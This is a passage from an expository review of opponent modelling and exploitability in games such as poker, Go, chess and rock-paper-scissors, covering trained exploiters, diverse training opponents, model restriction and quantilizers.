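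The agent is also slow to exploit an opponent, because it waits for statistical proof that the opponent has a weakness. Of 12 opponents that deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations, it tried to exploit one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents each made a blunder that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 a hand, but the situation arose so rarely that the agent won nothing extra in 800 hands.

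Checking a strategy took about three milliseconds in Leduc, far less time than computing it. But the guarantee covers only games small enough for exact calculation, which rules out no-limit hold'em.

### Safe ways to collect better data

A safe agent can still have a model of its opponent that never improves. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) studies this problem in poker, where a fold hides the opponent's cards. Suppose an opponent has equal numbers of strong and weak hands and folds to half of all bets. It may fold 80% of its weak hands and 20% of its strong ones, or the reverse. An agent that estimates folding rates only from the hands it sees will find no folds of either kind, however long it plays.

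In Guo's solution, the agent makes sure it sees the opponent's cards whenever the opponent does not fold, for instance by calling until the end of the hand. Suppose strong hands make up 50% of deals and the opponent shows a strong hand in 40% of all deals. The agent can then work out that the opponent must have folded strong hands in the other 10% of deals, or one strong hand in five.

The agent chooses these tests only from strategies whose worst-case result stays above a set minimum, which limits how much it can lose by experimenting, even against an adversary. But this restriction also limits how often it can reach the situation it wants to test. If it can reach that situation in 1% of hands instead of 10%, it needs roughly ten times as many hands for the same accuracy. Halving the error takes about four times as many hands.

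Over a million hands, the gain that the agent could guarantee against an opponent who folded too often was 43% higher with the method than with public actions alone. The floor on the agent's results holds against any opponent, but the estimates assume one who does not change. An opponent who recognises the tests could still mislead the agent, though the harm to the agent would be limited.

### Testing with a trained exploiter

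When a game is too large to compute an exact best response, developers can train a second agent to beat the one they want to test. Timbers and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning and search, keeping the tested agent fixed. The second agent's winnings give only a lower bound on the tested agent's exploitability.

They compared their exploiter with local best response, the poker test described earlier, on three very simple players whose true exploitability in this simplified version of hold'em is known.

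| Player | Share of exploitability found by the trained exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Chooses at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each test missed about a third of one player's weakness, although these players are extremely easy to beat. Taking the better result for each player would have found at least 98.9% of the weakness, so it helps to use tests that work in different ways.

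The exploiter can also fail completely. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and tested the exploiter against versions saved at different stages. The exploiter learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions could still be beaten, since even the final program could not beat the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish.

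If an exploiter wins none of 1,000 games, its true win rate is probably below 0.3%. But this limit applies only to that exploiter. The first defended version of KataGo, for example, resisted the original ring attack but lost to the gift attack. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, especially if the attacker never started to improve.

The effort needed to find an exploit is still useful information. A chess program that loses to one obscure line of play has the same exploitability as one that always resigns, because both can lose every game. Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, therefore tests strategies against a series of increasingly capable exploiters. The tests show how capable an opponent must be to do damage, which helps assess the risk from likely opponents but does not limit what the best opponent could win.

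### Training against varied opponents

Developers can also train an agent against many different opponents, so that it depends less on any one model. The protection this gives depends on which opponents are included. Suppose an agent prepares for two opponents in rock-paper-scissors, one who always plays rock and one who always plays scissors. To get the best guaranteed result against either, it should play rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

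| Opponent | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.33 |
| Always scissors | +0.33 |
| Always paper | −0.67 |

The agent also earns 0.33 against any mixture of rock and scissors, so the protection extends to opponents it never faced in training. But it loses heavily to paper, which none of the training opponents plays. If the population also included an opponent that always plays paper, the agent would play uniformly and could not be exploited.

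Training with varied partners has the clearest measured benefits when the partners are cooperative. In Zhang and colleagues' meeting game, adding varied partners to the training about doubled the score. Variety helped less in Go, where new attackers still beat a version of KataGo trained against a series of earlier attackers.

Davis trained strategies for Leduc hold'em against opponents that learn. The opponents sampled possible continuations to find ways to beat each strategy, and training improved the strategy against those responses. The trained strategies did better against such opponents than a Nash equilibrium strategy did. Davis also proves that, for a broad class of response methods, training converges to the best possible strategy against the method used. These strategies may still have weaknesses that limited sampling does not reveal, so the result does not extend to stronger opponents.

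### Richer models

A natural remedy for a misspecified model is to let the agent consider more hypotheses. This works well when the opponent does not react and there is enough data, as with the learner that needed a separate defence rate for each stake.

More data helps only if the agent's method can learn the opponent's real strategy from it. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that existing methods may not converge to a fixed opponent's real strategy even as the number of games grows without limit. It proposes a method that does converge, but Guo notes that such guarantees require the agent to keep reaching the relevant situations and to observe enough there to tell the possible strategies apart.

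When others react to what a learner can do, a richer set of models to choose from may leave the learner worse off, even with unlimited data. These models are strategies or prediction rules, and need not be models of an opponent. Handina and Mazumdar (2024) prove this result for a large class of two-player games in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*. If a game has only one equilibrium and another outcome would be better for both players, then under some technical conditions the learner can reach a better equilibrium by ruling out some of its own options.

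In one of their examples, some people submit random data if a learner uses certain information about them against their wishes. Suppose the learner makes a yes-or-no prediction and 40% of people would respond this way. The table gives illustrative error rates.

| | Learner uses all the information | Learner uses only permitted information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits honest data | 5% | 10% |
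| 40% submit random data | 23% | 26% |

Whatever data people submit, the learner makes fewer errors if it uses all the information. A learner that can use all of it therefore does, people respond with random data, and its error rate is 23%. A learner that can't use the disputed information receives honest data, and its error rate is only 10%. The restriction works as a commitment, much like the mistaken belief that led a firm to sell more and its rival to sell less.

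The theorem shows that a helpful restriction exists but not how to find it, and finding it may require knowing the other side's objective. Handina and Mazumdar also give a method that tries several sets of models and gradually discards the worse ones, but it assumes that both sides learn by gradient descent.

The result doesn't hold in zero-sum games, or when the learner commits to a strategy before the others respond. In those cases, with unlimited data, having more options never lowers the learner's equilibrium payoff. The result is therefore no reason to use a simpler model against a pure adversary, although limited data may be one.

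### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Another approach is to stop the agent from fully optimising against its model. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, starts from a reference distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take. It then picks at random from the highest-scoring actions, for example the top 10%.

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% chooses any action at most ten times as often as the reference does. Suppose one reference action in 1,000 is a disaster that the model badly overrates. A full optimiser might choose it every time, but the quantilizer will choose it at most 1% of the time.

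Manheim accepts that such limits can prevent accidental over-optimisation, but argues that they do not effectively defend against agents that set out to exploit others. Rock-paper-scissors supports this. With uniform play as the reference and the 40–30–30 model, a quantilizer that uses the top third always plays paper, so an opponent can win every round by playing scissors. One that uses the top two thirds plays paper and rock equally often. It gains an average of 0.05 a round if the model is right, but can lose an average of 0.5 a round if the model is wrong. Mixing paper with uniform play gives the same ratio of gain to risk.

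The objection is too strong if the agent starts from a reference strategy that is known to be safe and has to stay close to it. Let *h* be the reference and *d* the total variation distance between *h* and the agent's strategy *s*. By the same argument as for the 2*Rd* bound,

ex(*s*) ≤ ex(*h*) + *Rd*.

This holds even if the opponent knows *s* and replies as well as possible. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues used a penalty of strength *λ* to keep agents near human play. In rock-paper-scissors, with uniform play as the reference and *λ* = 1, an agent using the 40–30–30 model plays paper 36.7% of the time, rock 33.2% and scissors 30.1%. It gains less than 0.007 a round and can lose at most 0.035. With *λ* = 0.01, the agent almost always plays paper and loses this protection.

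The reference also has to be safe. Human play is a sensible reference for an agent that needs to cooperate with people, but an agent that stays close to it may keep human players' exploitable weaknesses. In the three-player game of heads and tails, no reference strategy guarantees more than −1 a round.
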